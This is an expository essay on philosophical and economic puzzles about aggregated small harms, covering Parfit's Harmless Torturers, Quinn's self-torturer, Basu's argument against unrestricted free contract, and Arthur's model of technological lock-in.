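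Deciding who belongs to the set is harder. Parfit chooses the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That works for the two gunmen. But any 21 of the 81 buyers could have let the rival in by refusing, so there are many smallest groups and no reason to pick one. Parfit noticed the same difficulty with five people on a platform that needs four. In a revised printing of the chapter, *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, he relies on what people believe, so that someone who thinks a group is already big enough to do its good work has no moral reason to join it. The equivalent rule for harmful groups would excuse a gunman who knew that the other man was about to fire, so it can't be the whole answer.

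*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) offers a way to keep the gunman responsible. An act can be part of what causes a harm even if the harm would have happened without it. On this account, each of the 81 signatures counts because it helped keep the rival out, while a buyer who cheered the others on but didn't sign is not a member of the set.

The third mistake is to treat a very small chance as no chance. Parfit took one estimate that a voter in a large, closely fought American state had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is

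(average benefit per American × 200 million) / 100 million,

or twice the average benefit. So the vote is worth casting, for someone who cares about everybody equally, if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half of what voting costs. Small chances also matter when people take them often. If a hundred reactors each had a thousand parts with a one-in-a-million daily chance of causing a catastrophe, engineers who ignored such chances could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

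In the market with 10,000 buyers, a 0.8% chance of being decisive was too small to put a buyer off signing. But if she is decisive, all 10,000 buyers pay about 4 more, so her signature costs the group an expected 320. If she ignores the chance because it is small, she ignores almost everything at stake in her decision.

### Effects too small to notice

The fourth mistake Parfit identifies is to ignore an act's effects on other people because each effect is trivial. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus may delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. Nobody would complain about two seconds, but the delays add up to more than half an hour. If he saves ten minutes and everyone else reasons as he does, they all arrive late. In the union example, a worker who signs takes one cent an hour from each of her 999 colleagues, or $9.99 an hour in all. She can easily think that nobody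 would withhold permission over a cent, so she need not ask.

The fifth mistake is to ignore effects that nobody can notice. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once a hundred people have poured, every man will get a tenth of a pint, and Parfit assumes that he could not notice a thousandth more. Anyone who thinks that unnoticeable effects never matter cannot explain why the other 900 should pour, although together they would turn a tenth of a pint into a full one. The corresponding mistake about consent is to think that a step doesn't need a person's consent if she will never notice its effect.

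### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit's best-known example is about harm. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Her torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and she ends up in severe pain, although she cannot feel the difference that any one turn makes. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once.

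| | Bad Old Days | Harmless Torturers |
|---|---|---|
| What each torturer does | 1,000 turns on one victim | 1 turn on each of 1,000 victims |
| What each victim receives | 1,000 turns from one torturer | 1 turn from each of 1,000 torturers |
| Turns in total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Can a victim feel what one torturer does? | Yes | No |

The victims suffer just as much as before. But each torturer can now say that he has made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

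Parfit thought the torturers were obviously still acting wrongly, and he offered two explanations. One is that each torturer makes a thousand people's pain very slightly worse. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, calculates that a press adds on average a thousandth of a full torture to each of a thousand victims, which adds up to as much pain as fully torturing one person. The other explanation is that each torturer belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering, even if no member makes anyone's pain worse.

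The choice between them depends partly on whether pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. If it can't, then a victim's pain after one turn is no worse than before it, her pain after two turns is no worse than after one, and so on. If "no worse than" is also transitive, her agony at the end is no worse than the mild pain she started with, which is absurd. So either pain can get imperceptibly worse or "no worse than" is not transitive when applied to pain. Parfit accepted that pain can get imperceptibly worse, arguing that a person can mind her pain slightly more without noticing. Chappell adds that comparing pains felt at different times relies on memory, which is unlikely to preserve every detail.

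Shrader-Frechette accepts Parfit's conclusion but thinks that pain is a poor model for most harm. She would ask whether an act increases someone's risk. Her examples include some 400,000 American servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. The government denied responsibility for the effects of single exposures, arguing that the many other exposures needed to cause noticeable harm had not occurred. When she wrote, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men. Under her test, someone could object to one dose without first proving how many others there had been.

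Parfit tested his two explanations on a case in which only one torturer comes to work. Illness has already put the victims in about as much pain as 500 turns would, and the torturer adds one more turn to each. His press has the same small effects as each of the other torturers' presses, so if he does nothing wrong, those effects can't be what makes their presses wrong. In the first printing, Parfit was inclined to think this man acted wrongly, but he recommended the explanation about groups because more people would accept it. In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, as revised, he preferred to appeal to single acts, and asked how it could matter whether someone adds to pain caused by other people or by nature.

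McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, agrees that it can't matter, but he thinks the total amount of pain is the wrong measure. He imagines a thousand people who each give a barely noticeable shock to a different thousand victims, so that a million people each feel a slight annoyance. Each attacker causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer whose shocks were just noticeable, but her act seems far less serious. McMahan thinks this is because only the Harmless Torturer adds to an agony. If he is right, someone asked to allow one more small burden needs to know how much the people who will bear it are already bearing.

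### When the victim agrees to every turn

Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, uses a version with one victim, in which a large number of torturers each add an equal fraction of 1,000 volts. Suppose there are a thousand of them, adding one volt each, and that every one of them asks the victim first. She knows that she won't feel the difference, so she says yes. After she has said yes a thousand times, she is in agony. (In Warren Quinn's related case of the self-torturer, one man turns the dial on himself for money.)

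Whether anyone has wronged her depends first on what she knew. If each operator let her believe that his turn was the only one, her consent was probably not valid, for the ordinary reason that they all withheld something she obviously needed to know.

The case is harder if she knows about all thousand operators and knows what 1,000 volts feels like, but considers each request separately and never finds a turn worth refusing. Each operator then has her permission for exactly what he does. If turning the dial by one volt is wrong only because of what that turn does to her, she has released him from the duty not to do it, and nobody wrongs her. But if it is wrong because he is joining in her torture, as the explanation about groups holds, her permission may not be enough, because she agreed to an added volt and was never asked whether he could help to torture her. All thousand operators may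 then have wronged her, even though each asked before turning the dial.

What she has agreed to is at least a thousand separate turns. It is doubtful that she has agreed to the agony, because nobody put that question to her and she would presumably have said no. Still, the agony consists of nothing but the turns she allowed, and she could have stopped it at any point. The operators are not all in the same position either. The fifth is asking a comfortable woman for one volt, while the nine-hundredth is asking a woman in severe pain, and he has much more reason to check whether she wants to go on at all. (Parfit's later work on what people could rationally consent to raises a different question, since here the victim's consent is actual.)

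Her case also breaks the chain argument, and which condition fails depends on Parfit's dilemma about pain. If pain can get imperceptibly worse, each turn harmed her slightly without her knowing it, so the third condition, that she knew the result of each step, fails. If it can't, each state was no worse for her than the one before, yet the last was much worse than the first, so her preferences are not transitive and the second condition fails. Kaushik Basu's argument about contracts draws on the same example.

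### Parfit's reversal

Parfit later decided that the second mistake was not a mistake. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote of the effects of what people do together that "the mistake was mine: we never need to appeal to these effects".

Parfit began by distinguishing what would be best given all the facts from what a person ought to do given what she has reason to believe. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability, and someone must close one of three floodgates. Closing the first saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine either way. The expected numbers saved are 5, 5 and 9, so she ought to close the third gate, even though one of the other two would certainly save all ten. Parfit thought that people should decide by expected results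 in this way. Since only individuals make decisions, a theory that tells each individual what to do gives them all the guidance they need.

That deals with most versions of the two gunmen. If neither knew about the other, each had reason to believe he was shortening a man's life. If they planned it together, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing to the plan. If each is only fairly sure that the other will fire, he should still hold back, since that can't make things worse and might save the man. In the remaining version, each is certain that the other will fire, but they have no plan. Parfit looked to their motives in that case, and did not claim that the effects of either shot would be enough to condemn it.

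For small effects like those of the torturers, he had two reasons for preferring single acts, though he only sketched them in a note for a section he had not yet written. One is that we can't tell who belongs to a harmful or helpful group without looking at what each act does. If the water cart is already full, someone who pours in another pint does the same thing as everyone else, but his pint overflows and helps nobody. The other is that an equal share of the total is a fair measure of how strongly each person should object to joining in only if every act adds the same amount. If the first 500 turns of a dial did nearly all the damage, an equal share would greatly exaggerate what the last turn did.

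Parfit still thought that remembering the group could be useful, because people find it hard to feel strongly about tiny effects on strangers. His example was a driver in Los Angeles who doesn't repair the purifier on his exhaust. But he preferred another exercise, based on cases by Jonathan Glover, of imagining that everything your act does to many people falls on one person instead. The worker who takes two cents an hour to stay out of the union would then be taking $9.99 an hour from a single colleague, which few people would do without asking. McMahan's example suggests a limit to the exercise, since taking a cent from each of 999 people who lose nothing else is probably less serious than taking $9.99 from one. In the union case the cents add up, because every colleague who signs takes another cent.

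On this later view, someone asked to agree to a step need only consider the likely effects of her own agreement, as long as she counts all of them.

### Whether one contribution makes a difference

Spiekermann sets out four claims about cases like the Harmless Torturers. Each is plausible, but they cannot all be true.

1. Whether an act is wrong depends only on its own consequences, with everyone else's acts held fixed.
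2. An act is wrong only if someone can be expected to experience harm as a consequence.
3. There are cases in which all the contributions together hurt the victim badly, but no single contribution changes what she experiences.
4. Every contribution is wrong.

If the third claim is true, a single press has no consequence that anyone experiences. The first two claims then imply that the press is not wrong, which contradicts the fourth. Parfit originally resolved the contradiction by giving up the first claim. He later kept that claim and gave up the second, counting harm that the victim doesn't notice.

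In 2011 the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued against the third claim. Ask the victim after every turn whether she is in pain. She says no at the start and yes at the end, so at some point her answer must change from one turn to the next. Kagan inferred that at least one turn must make a difference to how she feels. Nobody knows in advance which one it will be, so each turn carries a risk. Suppose that one turn in 100 causes 100 units of harm and the rest cause none. The expected harm of any one turn is

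1/100 × 100 = 1 unit,

which is exactly what it would be if every turn did one unit of harm. Someone asked to agree to one turn should therefore treat it as costing a unit, even though she will probably feel nothing, and should refuse if the turn brings less than a unit of benefit.

Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that the victim's answer can change even though the feeling does not. As Spiekermann explains, a victim might say without contradiction that this turn feels just like the last one and that she is now in pain, when a moment ago she said she wasn't. Similarly, people watching a colour fade slowly from green to orange can be sure that it has changed even though no two neighbouring shades look different. There may be no sharp threshold for any turn to cross, in which case Kagan's calculation cannot be applied. A person asked to agree to the next turn could not find a reason to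 refuse in how that turn would feel, so she would have to consider the whole series.

Chappell sides with Kagan. If every state felt exactly the same as the one before it, the last would feel exactly the same as the first, because identity, unlike indistinguishability, is always transitive. Since the first and last feel different, some neighbouring states must also feel different, whether or not the victim can tell. This is a strong reply if there is always a precise fact about how a pain feels. Someone who thinks feelings are vague, or that only noticeable differences matter, has less reason to accept it.

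Spiekermann accepts the third claim and revises the first. If the victim can feel two turns but not one, then one turn matters because it could be half of a pair that she feels. On his view, it adds to the expected harm as long as the other turn is neither certain to happen nor certain not to. If 999 people have already pressed their buttons and can't undo it, he would permit the last press, whereas Parfit would condemn it. So the same request could be harmful in the middle of a series, when other people's choices are still open, but harmless at the end, which is awkward because that is when the victim is in the most pain.

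Much of this disagreement is about sensations. Money, fish and minutes come in countable amounts whether or not anyone notices them, so Nefsky's argument has less force for most contracts. Another objection to Kagan applies even if there is a sharp threshold. The philosopher Mark Budolfson has argued that real supply chains contain buffers, such as spare stock and routine waste, which absorb small changes in demand. If a shop orders chickens in crates of 100 but throws away a few dozen unsold ones every week, a customer who buys one chicken may have far less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing an order for another crate.

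The market with 100 buyers shows how much depends on that chance, even though the cost of crossing the threshold never changes.

| What a buyer believes about the other 99 | Her chance of being decisive | Expected loss to all buyers if she signs |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of signatures is equally likely | 1% | 4 |
| Each has a 60% chance of signing | about 8% | about 32 |
| Each has a 90% chance of signing | less than one in a trillion | practically nothing |

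In the first row, Kagan's method gives exactly the average, since 400 shared among 100 buyers is 4 each. In the last row, the average is useless because so many people are likely to sign that one refusal would almost certainly make no difference.

Buffers don't always eliminate the expected effect of a lost sale. A shop that never reduced its orders when sales fell would eventually run out of room, so if most lost sales don't affect its orders, the few that do may have a large effect. If a shop cuts its order by 10,000 chickens once in every 10,000 lost sales, the expected effect of losing one sale is still one chicken. Waste can reduce this figure, as can lower prices that lead other customers to buy more. The size of the reduction depends on the particular trade and can't be worked out from thresholds alone.

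Budolfson's objection means that someone asked to agree to one step cannot judge the expected harm of agreeing just by dividing the total harm by the number of people. She would also need to know how close the series is to a point where her answer matters, and often only the person asking knows that. If she learns that her answer will almost certainly have no effect, the expected harm gives her very little reason to refuse. Any stronger reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as a promise to the others or the unfairness of leaving them to hold out alone.

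## Chains of small steps that each look like an improvement

The chain argument's second condition is that preferences are transitive. This condition has been hard to isolate in the cases so far because each person's result also depended on other people's choices. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a series in which one person makes every choice and bears all the consequences.

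### The self-torturer

A woman wears a device that passes a constant electric current through her body. Its dial has settings numbered 0 to 1,000, and she may first experiment with them for as long as she likes. She feels nothing at 0 and excruciating pain at 1,000. She can tell two settings apart if they are far enough from each other, but she feels no difference between neighbouring ones. After that, she may turn the dial up by one once a week, for $10,000 each time. She can stop whenever she likes, but she can never turn the dial back, so she will live with the final setting for the rest of her life.

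Each week she has a good reason to accept, since she gains $10,000 and feels no worse. If she always accepts, then after 1,000 weeks (about 19 years) she has $10 million and is in agony. She would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

So she prefers every setting to the one before it, with the money included, but she prefers the first to the last. The other four conditions of the chain argument seem to hold. Nobody else is affected, she has already felt every setting, her preferences stay the same, and the dial stays where it is if she refuses an offer. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn as saying that most of us are like this in one way or another. One more bite of food won't make us look fatter, but very many bites will.

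### Making a plan and keeping to it

Quinn's solution is for her to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. Suppose she settles on 25, where she will have $250,000 and very little pain. When she gets there she will still prefer 26, but Quinn thinks she should stop anyway. This conflicts with a common view of rationality, on which it makes no sense to turn down something you prefer, all things considered. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) describes one approach to such cases as asking when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

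The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that she should keep to the plan. If she gives it up at 25, she has little reason to think she will keep to any later plan, so she can expect to go all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before the agony, with or without a plan. If she goes on to 26 and stops there, she has another $10,000 and no noticeable increase in pain, and it is hard to say what she did wrong. They make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh, who proposed picking a stopping point at random from the settings that are clearly safe.

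They do accept that someone who knows she will either keep to her plan or continue to the last step should keep to the plan. A plan is then a sensible precaution for a person who doesn't trust herself, which may describe most people, but this doesn't explain why stopping is rational for someone who trusts herself.

### Projects with no exact finishing point

Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution starts from what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. An example is writing a book. The writer could skip any particular minute of typing and still finish. But if she reads another newspaper article every time she would rather do that than write, she will never finish the book.

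Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that someone writing a book is required to do enough work over the whole period to produce an acceptable one. At single moments, she is permitted, but not required, to work on it even though she would rather be doing something else. If she never writes the book, she has been irrational over the whole period, though it may not have been irrational to read any one of the articles she read instead. They call this "top-down irrationality".

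The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live a life fairly free of pain. She won't make enough money if she refuses every offer, and she will end up in too much pain if she accepts them all. She therefore has to stop somewhere acceptable, and once she has made enough money she may stop at any setting, even though she would prefer the next $10,000.

This solution lets the self-torturer treat a single offer differently from the same offer in a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose bad back causes him as much pain as she feels at one of the dial's settings. Researchers offer him a large sum for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows there won't be a second. Almost anyone would take the money. But if the self-torturer should refuse at that setting because the extra pain outweighs the pay, Barry should refuse too, since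 he faces the same trade. Tenenbaum and Raffman think any good solution must allow Barry to accept and still require the self-torturer to stop before the end.

Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's reasoning fails for most vague projects, including the self-torturer's. In the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing them all does. If the self-torturer's case is only another example of this paradox, her trouble comes from vague words and gives no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated this objection, arguing that at each setting she has to decide whether the money makes up for the extra pain, not just say where bearable pain ends.

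### Whether the preferences really go in a circle

*Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) denies that she should have these preferences. Suppose she tries each setting many times and records how it feels. At setting 10 she might write "no discomfort" 82% of the time and "slight discomfort" 18% of the time. The records for 0 and 1,000 obviously differ, so, as in Chappell's argument about the torturers' victims, at least one turn must make a difference. The turn from 10 to 11, for example, might change the percentages to 81% and 19%.

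This can be true even if her perception is limited. A meter that displays only whole kilovolts is crude, but if someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, the display still changes from 0 to 1 at some point. Two settings can also seem identical when she compares only those two, for instance because her memory of the first blends into the second, but still produce different records when she goes through the whole series.

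She might accept this and keep turning the dial, because a one-point rise in the chance of slight discomfort seems trivial next to $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore think she is using a common shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect and different in another, people tend to ignore the respect in which they are similar. Suppose an employer comparing three job applicants ignores any difference of one point.

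| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

Suppose an employer choosing between two applicants picks the more intelligent one, or the more experienced one if they are similar in intelligence. X is slightly less intelligent than Y but more experienced, so the employer prefers X to Y, and prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But the two small differences in intelligence add up to one the employer no longer ignores, so the employer prefers Z to X, and the preferences form a circle. The psychologist Amos Tversky got people to make circular choices like these, and when he told them, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

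The self-torturer can compare each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour. She might decide that moving to 11, with its $110,000, is as good as staying at 0 with $60,000. She might also be willing to pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than move to 749, even though 749 comes with $7.49 million. Setting 11 is then worth 60,000 to her and setting 749 is worth −50,000. She can give every setting a number this way, though very low settings need a different baseline because they are too similar to 0. Since 1,000 is worth less to her than 0, the numbers must fall somewhere, so at least one turn that looked like an improvement was not.

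Tenenbaum and Raffman are unconvinced. Tversky's subjects recognised a mistake, but people who understand the self-torturer's predicament still want each $10,000 and still don't want the agony, and they don't know which preference to give up. Voorhoeve and Binmore concede that people may feel drawn to the same choices again. Tenenbaum and Raffman also ask what the shortcut gets wrong. A shortcut for estimating distances can go wrong because there is a true distance, but it is less clear that pain has a true price apart from what the self-torturer is willing to accept.

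Tenenbaum and Raffman also offer a case in which damage does not build up, because each cigarette has the same very small chance of causing cancer, whatever someone has smoked before. The trade is then identical every time, so on the standard theory a person with stable preferences should smoke whenever she can or not at all. They think it is plainly reasonable to smoke a few and quit. A defender of the standard theory could reply that if one cigarette is worth its risk, so is the next, and that this smoker is ignoring a small chance because it is small, which was the third mistake Parfit identified.

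The dispute affects what is wrong with her thousand agreements. If Voorhoeve and Binmore are right, at least one agreement was a mistake, and the chain argument still holds for the preferences she would have after correcting it. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, each agreement could have been reasonable on its own. Either way, her agreements are poor evidence of what she thinks of setting 1,000. To find out, someone would have to ask her to compare it directly with setting 0.

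### The Pareto principle and the principle of free contract

The economist Kaushik Basu argues that the same thing can happen to a group of people who sign contracts. In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (2007), he recalls that a lawyer asked for his help in 1995. The lawyer's client had lent $500,000 to a restaurant owner at 12% interest, and the owner was trying to escape the debt because California capped interest at 11%. Basu wrote to the judge that the cap was unreasonable, since two competent adults had made a bargain that hurt nobody else.

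He was relying on what economists call the *principle of free contract*. If adults voluntarily agree to a contract and it has no bad effects on anyone else, the government should not stop it. This seems to follow from the *Pareto principle*, that a Pareto improvement is desirable and nobody should prevent it. A contract that both parties want and that harms no one else is a Pareto improvement.

Basu accepts the Pareto principle, with one qualification described below, but he denies that it always supports free contract. He asks whether the law could ever forbid workers to accept dangerous conditions, sexual harassment or a ban on joining a union in return for better pay, if they agree knowingly and without coercion. He rejects the usual argument that unequal bargaining power makes such contracts invalid. He says that if courts refused to enforce contracts between rich and poor, the rich would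 stop making them, and poor people would find it harder to borrow.

Basu's alternative, the large-numbers argument, which he takes from Parfit, is that each contract of a certain kind can be harmless even though all of them together do harm. Neeman's buyers and workers lost a little, or risked losing, when others signed. Basu wants a case in which one signature has no effect on anyone else at all.

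### Infinitely many people

In his first model there are infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each decides whether to sign. Everybody's well-being depends partly on a shared condition, which is at a high level H if only finitely many people sign and at a low level L if infinitely many do. Person i also gets something from her own choice, written gᵢ(1) if she signs and gᵢ(0) if she doesn't. Her payoff is therefore

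H + gᵢ(xᵢ) if finitely many people sign,

L + gᵢ(xᵢ) if infinitely many people sign,

where xᵢ is 1 if she signs and 0 if she doesn't. One more signature can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no single contract affects anyone except the person who signs it.

Suppose H is 10 and L is 4. Odd-numbered people gain 2 by signing, and even-numbered people would lose. Each odd-numbered person signs because she is better off doing so whatever the others do.

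| | Odd-numbered people | Even-numbered people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody signs | 10 | 10 |
| One odd-numbered person signs | 12 for her, 10 for the rest | 10 |
| A million odd-numbered people sign | 12 for those who sign, 10 for the rest | 10 |
| All odd-numbered people sign | 6 | 4 |

Everyone, including the people who want to sign the contract, would be better off if the law prohibited it. But once it is prohibited, an exception for one person would be a Pareto improvement, and so would an exception for a second. A government that granted every request for an exception would end up with the outcome in the last row.

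The preferences in this model are transitive, but the chain argument still fails because it adds one step at a time until the series ends, and this series never ends. After any finite number of exceptions, nobody has lost anything. Since every real labour market has a finite number of workers, the model by itself gives governments no reason to ban anything. The philosopher David Lewis objected to Basu in 1990 about using infinity to stand for large numbers, and Basu's second model does not use infinity.

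### Three people

Ada, Ben and Cem can each sign a contract to do hazardous work. 1 stands for someone who signs and 0 for someone who doesn't, so (1,0,0) means that only Ada has signed. Basu assumes that each of them prefers to sign, whatever the others have done. None of them sees any difference to their own well-being when one other person signs. But each prefers (0,0,0), where nobody has signed, to (1,1,1), where everybody has.

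| Change | For Ada | For Ben | For Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) to (1,0,0) | better | no different | no different |
| (1,0,0) to (1,1,0) | no different | better | no different |
| (1,1,0) to (1,1,1) | no different | no different | better |
| (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) | worse | worse | worse |

Each step is a Pareto improvement, but together the steps leave all three people worse off. This would be impossible if their preferences were transitive. Basu instead assumes *quasi-transitive* preferences, in which strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be. In his example, most people don't care about one more grain of sugar in their coffee, but they do care about the difference between no sugar and a few thousand grains. Similarly, Ada is indifferent to Ben's signature and then to Cem's, but not to the two together.

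Asking the people affected by a contract might remedy an ordinary externality, but it would not help here. If Ada asked Ben and Cem before signing, both would truthfully say that they didn't mind, and Ada and Cem would say the same to Ben. All three could agree to all three contracts and still end up with an outcome that none of them wants.

Going back from (1,1,1) to (0,0,0) would also be a Pareto improvement, so the changes form a circle. Whichever state the three are in, some change would benefit at least one of them and harm nobody. Basu therefore qualifies the Pareto principle, saying it does not apply where using it repeatedly would leave people worse off than when they began, or in a state that some like better and others like less. Without the principle, the case for allowing every harmless contract loses its main support.

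### Whom a ban protects

Basu supports a ban by comparing rules. If an adviser spoke to each of the three in turn, she would tell each to sign, and they would end up at (1,1,1). But if she had to choose one rule for everybody, either "always sign" or "never sign", she would choose "never sign", because all three prefer (0,0,0) to (1,1,1). She can choose that rule without finding fault with any single contract. Basu adds that governments often have to act through general rules because they can't examine every case.

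Choosing a rule is like making the self-torturer's plan. Basu mentions the economist Thomas Schelling's example of someone who decides not to wade more than ten yards into a sea full of sharks, though another foot would always be tempting. A worker like Ada, who wants an exemption from the ban, is like the self-torturer at 25, who can say that one more step would do no harm. But the self-torturer can decide to stop at 26, whereas Ada cannot control how many other people get exemptions.

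Basu argues that bans on dangerous work should be justified as protection for other workers, especially those with a strong aversion to such work, who may be worse off once a great many people have accepted it. Governments usually defend these bans by pointing to the health of the people who do the work. Basu thinks this is the wrong reason, since a worker who knowingly accepts the danger for more money is entitled to do so. He also thinks courts shouldn't treat her as the victim. In the three-person example everyone signs, so a ban protects each person from the other two signatures but also prevents her from signing.

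A ban can make some people worse off. In the infinite model, suppose the odd-numbered people gain 7 instead of 2 by signing. They then get 11 when all sign, compared with 10 under a ban, while the even-numbered people still get 4 instead of 10. Because a ban would help one group and hurt the other, the Pareto principle gives no reason to impose it. Under Basu's qualification, the principle gives no reason to reject it either, so the decision has to rest on something else, such as fairness. Many real bans would probably be like this, because some workers would want the extra pay even if everyone else took it too.

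### What the argument depends on

With finitely many people, the argument depends on differences that people don't notice, or at least don't care about one at a time. It may also need more than three people. Suppose each person has a fixed threshold and is indifferent to any change that doesn't exceed it. Ada prefers (1,0,0) to (0,0,0), and (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), so (1,0,0) must be more than two thresholds better for her than (1,1,1). But she is indifferent between (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), and between (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), so the gap can be at most two thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore can't produce her preferences, even though they are quasi-transitive.

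Four people are enough for a series of apparent improvements to leave everyone worse off. Suppose signing benefits the signer by 1.5 and harms each of the others by 1, and nobody notices a change of 1 or less. Everyone wants to sign, and nobody notices when any one other person does. Once all four have signed, each has gained 1.5 and lost 3, a net loss of 1.5 that everyone can notice.

These numbers also reveal a weakness, because each signature gives the signer 1.5 and takes 3 in total from the other three people. That is an ordinary externality that nobody has noticed. Basu says his case is not a standard externality, because a single contract has no effect on other workers. Whether he is right depends on whether something can be worse for a person without her noticing, the question that divided philosophers over the Harmless Torturers. If it can, individual contracts may do harm, and a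 government could tax each one instead of banning them.

Ada could even find out that Ben's signature matters to her. She can't tell (1,0,0) from (1,1,0) by comparing them directly, but she prefers (1,0,0) to (1,1,1) and is indifferent between (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). Tenenbaum and Raffman call this indirect comparison "triangulation". They show that if the first and last settings of the dial feel different to the self-torturer, she must be able to tell some neighbouring settings apart by comparing each with a third.

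Basu suggests looking behind the preferences that people report. He defines a person's "subliminal preference" as a transitive ranking that keeps all her strict preferences but may break her ties. Ada's ranking would have to count at least one of the other two signatures as a loss, though we can't tell which from what she says. Under any such rankings, (1,1,1) is worse for all three people than (0,0,0). If we also want to treat them alike, (0,0,0) is the only outcome left, which again supports a ban.

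Basu concedes that appealing to subliminal preferences overrules what people say about their own preferences. Ben says he doesn't mind if Ada signs, and the government replies that deep down he might. This also weakens the claim that the individual contracts are harmless. However, Basu doesn't need subliminal preferences to argue for a ban over no ban, since all three people say they prefer (0,0,0) to (1,1,1). He needs them only to justify refusing an exemption once the ban is in place, and a government that can't decide case by case has a practical reason to refuse anyway.

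Basu says he has shown only that this is logically possible, not that it happens in real labour markets. He still concludes that the law should ban contracts that permit sexual harassment, but a proof of possibility is not enough to support that conclusion. He does suggest how contracts against joining a union might cause harm. If the law allows them, many firms may offer them, and the terms of other jobs may get so much worse that the workers who most want a union lose out. Testing this would require finding out whether other jobs do get worse as the contracts spread. If they get slightly worse with each contract, Neeman's model already covers the case, and quasi-transitive preferences are not needed.

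Basu's argument about child labour, which he developed with Pham Hoang Van in 1998, relies on wages instead. If one poor family keeps its child out of work, the family gets poorer and adult wages barely change. If every family does, the shortage of workers can raise adult wages enough that parents no longer need their children to work. Basu thinks a limit on working hours could have a similar effect. He warns that either argument, this one or the one about large numbers, might not apply to workers in export zones who give up collective bargaining to get a job. If neither applies, he would allow the contracts, because a ban would probably hurt the workers it was meant to protect.

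## How small choices become hard to reverse

The self-torturer case meets the last two conditions of the chain argument. Those conditions fail if early choices make later refusals harder, or if the people choosing or their preferences change along the way.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how free choices can commit a whole market to one technology more or less by chance. He had set out the model in an earlier draft, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and each has to pick one technology and keep it. Half naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Both technologies have *increasing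 returns*, meaning they improve as more people adopt them.

Suppose farmers are choosing between two designs of windpump, A and B, which any workshop may build. A suits the light winds of the valley and B suits the hills. Workshops learn from experience, so each pump they build makes the next one of the same design better by 2. If they have already built a pumps of design A and b pumps of design B, the next buyer's payoffs are:

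| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| **Valley farmer** | 10 + 2a | 5 + 2b |
| **Hill farmer** | 5 + 2a | 10 + 2b |

At the start, valley farmers choose A and hill farmers choose B. But once A is at least three pumps ahead, 5 + 2a is greater than 10 + 2b, so hill farmers also do better with A. Every new purchase then adds to A's lead, and nobody buys B again. This is *lock-in*, a state that people reach through their own choices and then find impossible or very hard to leave.

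The same six farmers, with the same tastes, can produce quite different results.

| Order of arrival | What they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three valley farmers, then three hill farmers | A, A, A, A, A, A | Locked in to A |
| Three hill farmers, then three valley farmers | B, B, B, B, B, B | Locked in to B |
| Valley and hill farmers in turn | A, B, A, B, A, B | Still open |

With random arrivals, it takes nine purchases on average for one design to get three ahead, and either design is equally likely to do so. Someone who knew every farmer's tastes could predict that one design would take over, but not which one. This requires increasing returns. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first, so a lead tends to shrink and the effects of the order of arrival average out.

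A small subsidy can prevent lock-in but can't undo it. When the first hill farmer arrives after three valley farmers, A is worth 11 to her and B is worth 10, so a subsidy of 2 would make her choose B. After a hundred sales of A and none of B, the subsidy would have to exceed 195.

Lock-in doesn't necessarily make people worse off. The six farmers get a total of 75 when they all buy the same design, but only 72 when they alternate between designs, because they then share less experience. Which design wins still matters to later buyers. If the market settles on A, a hill farmer always gets 5 less than she would have if B had won, and a valley farmer gets 5 more.

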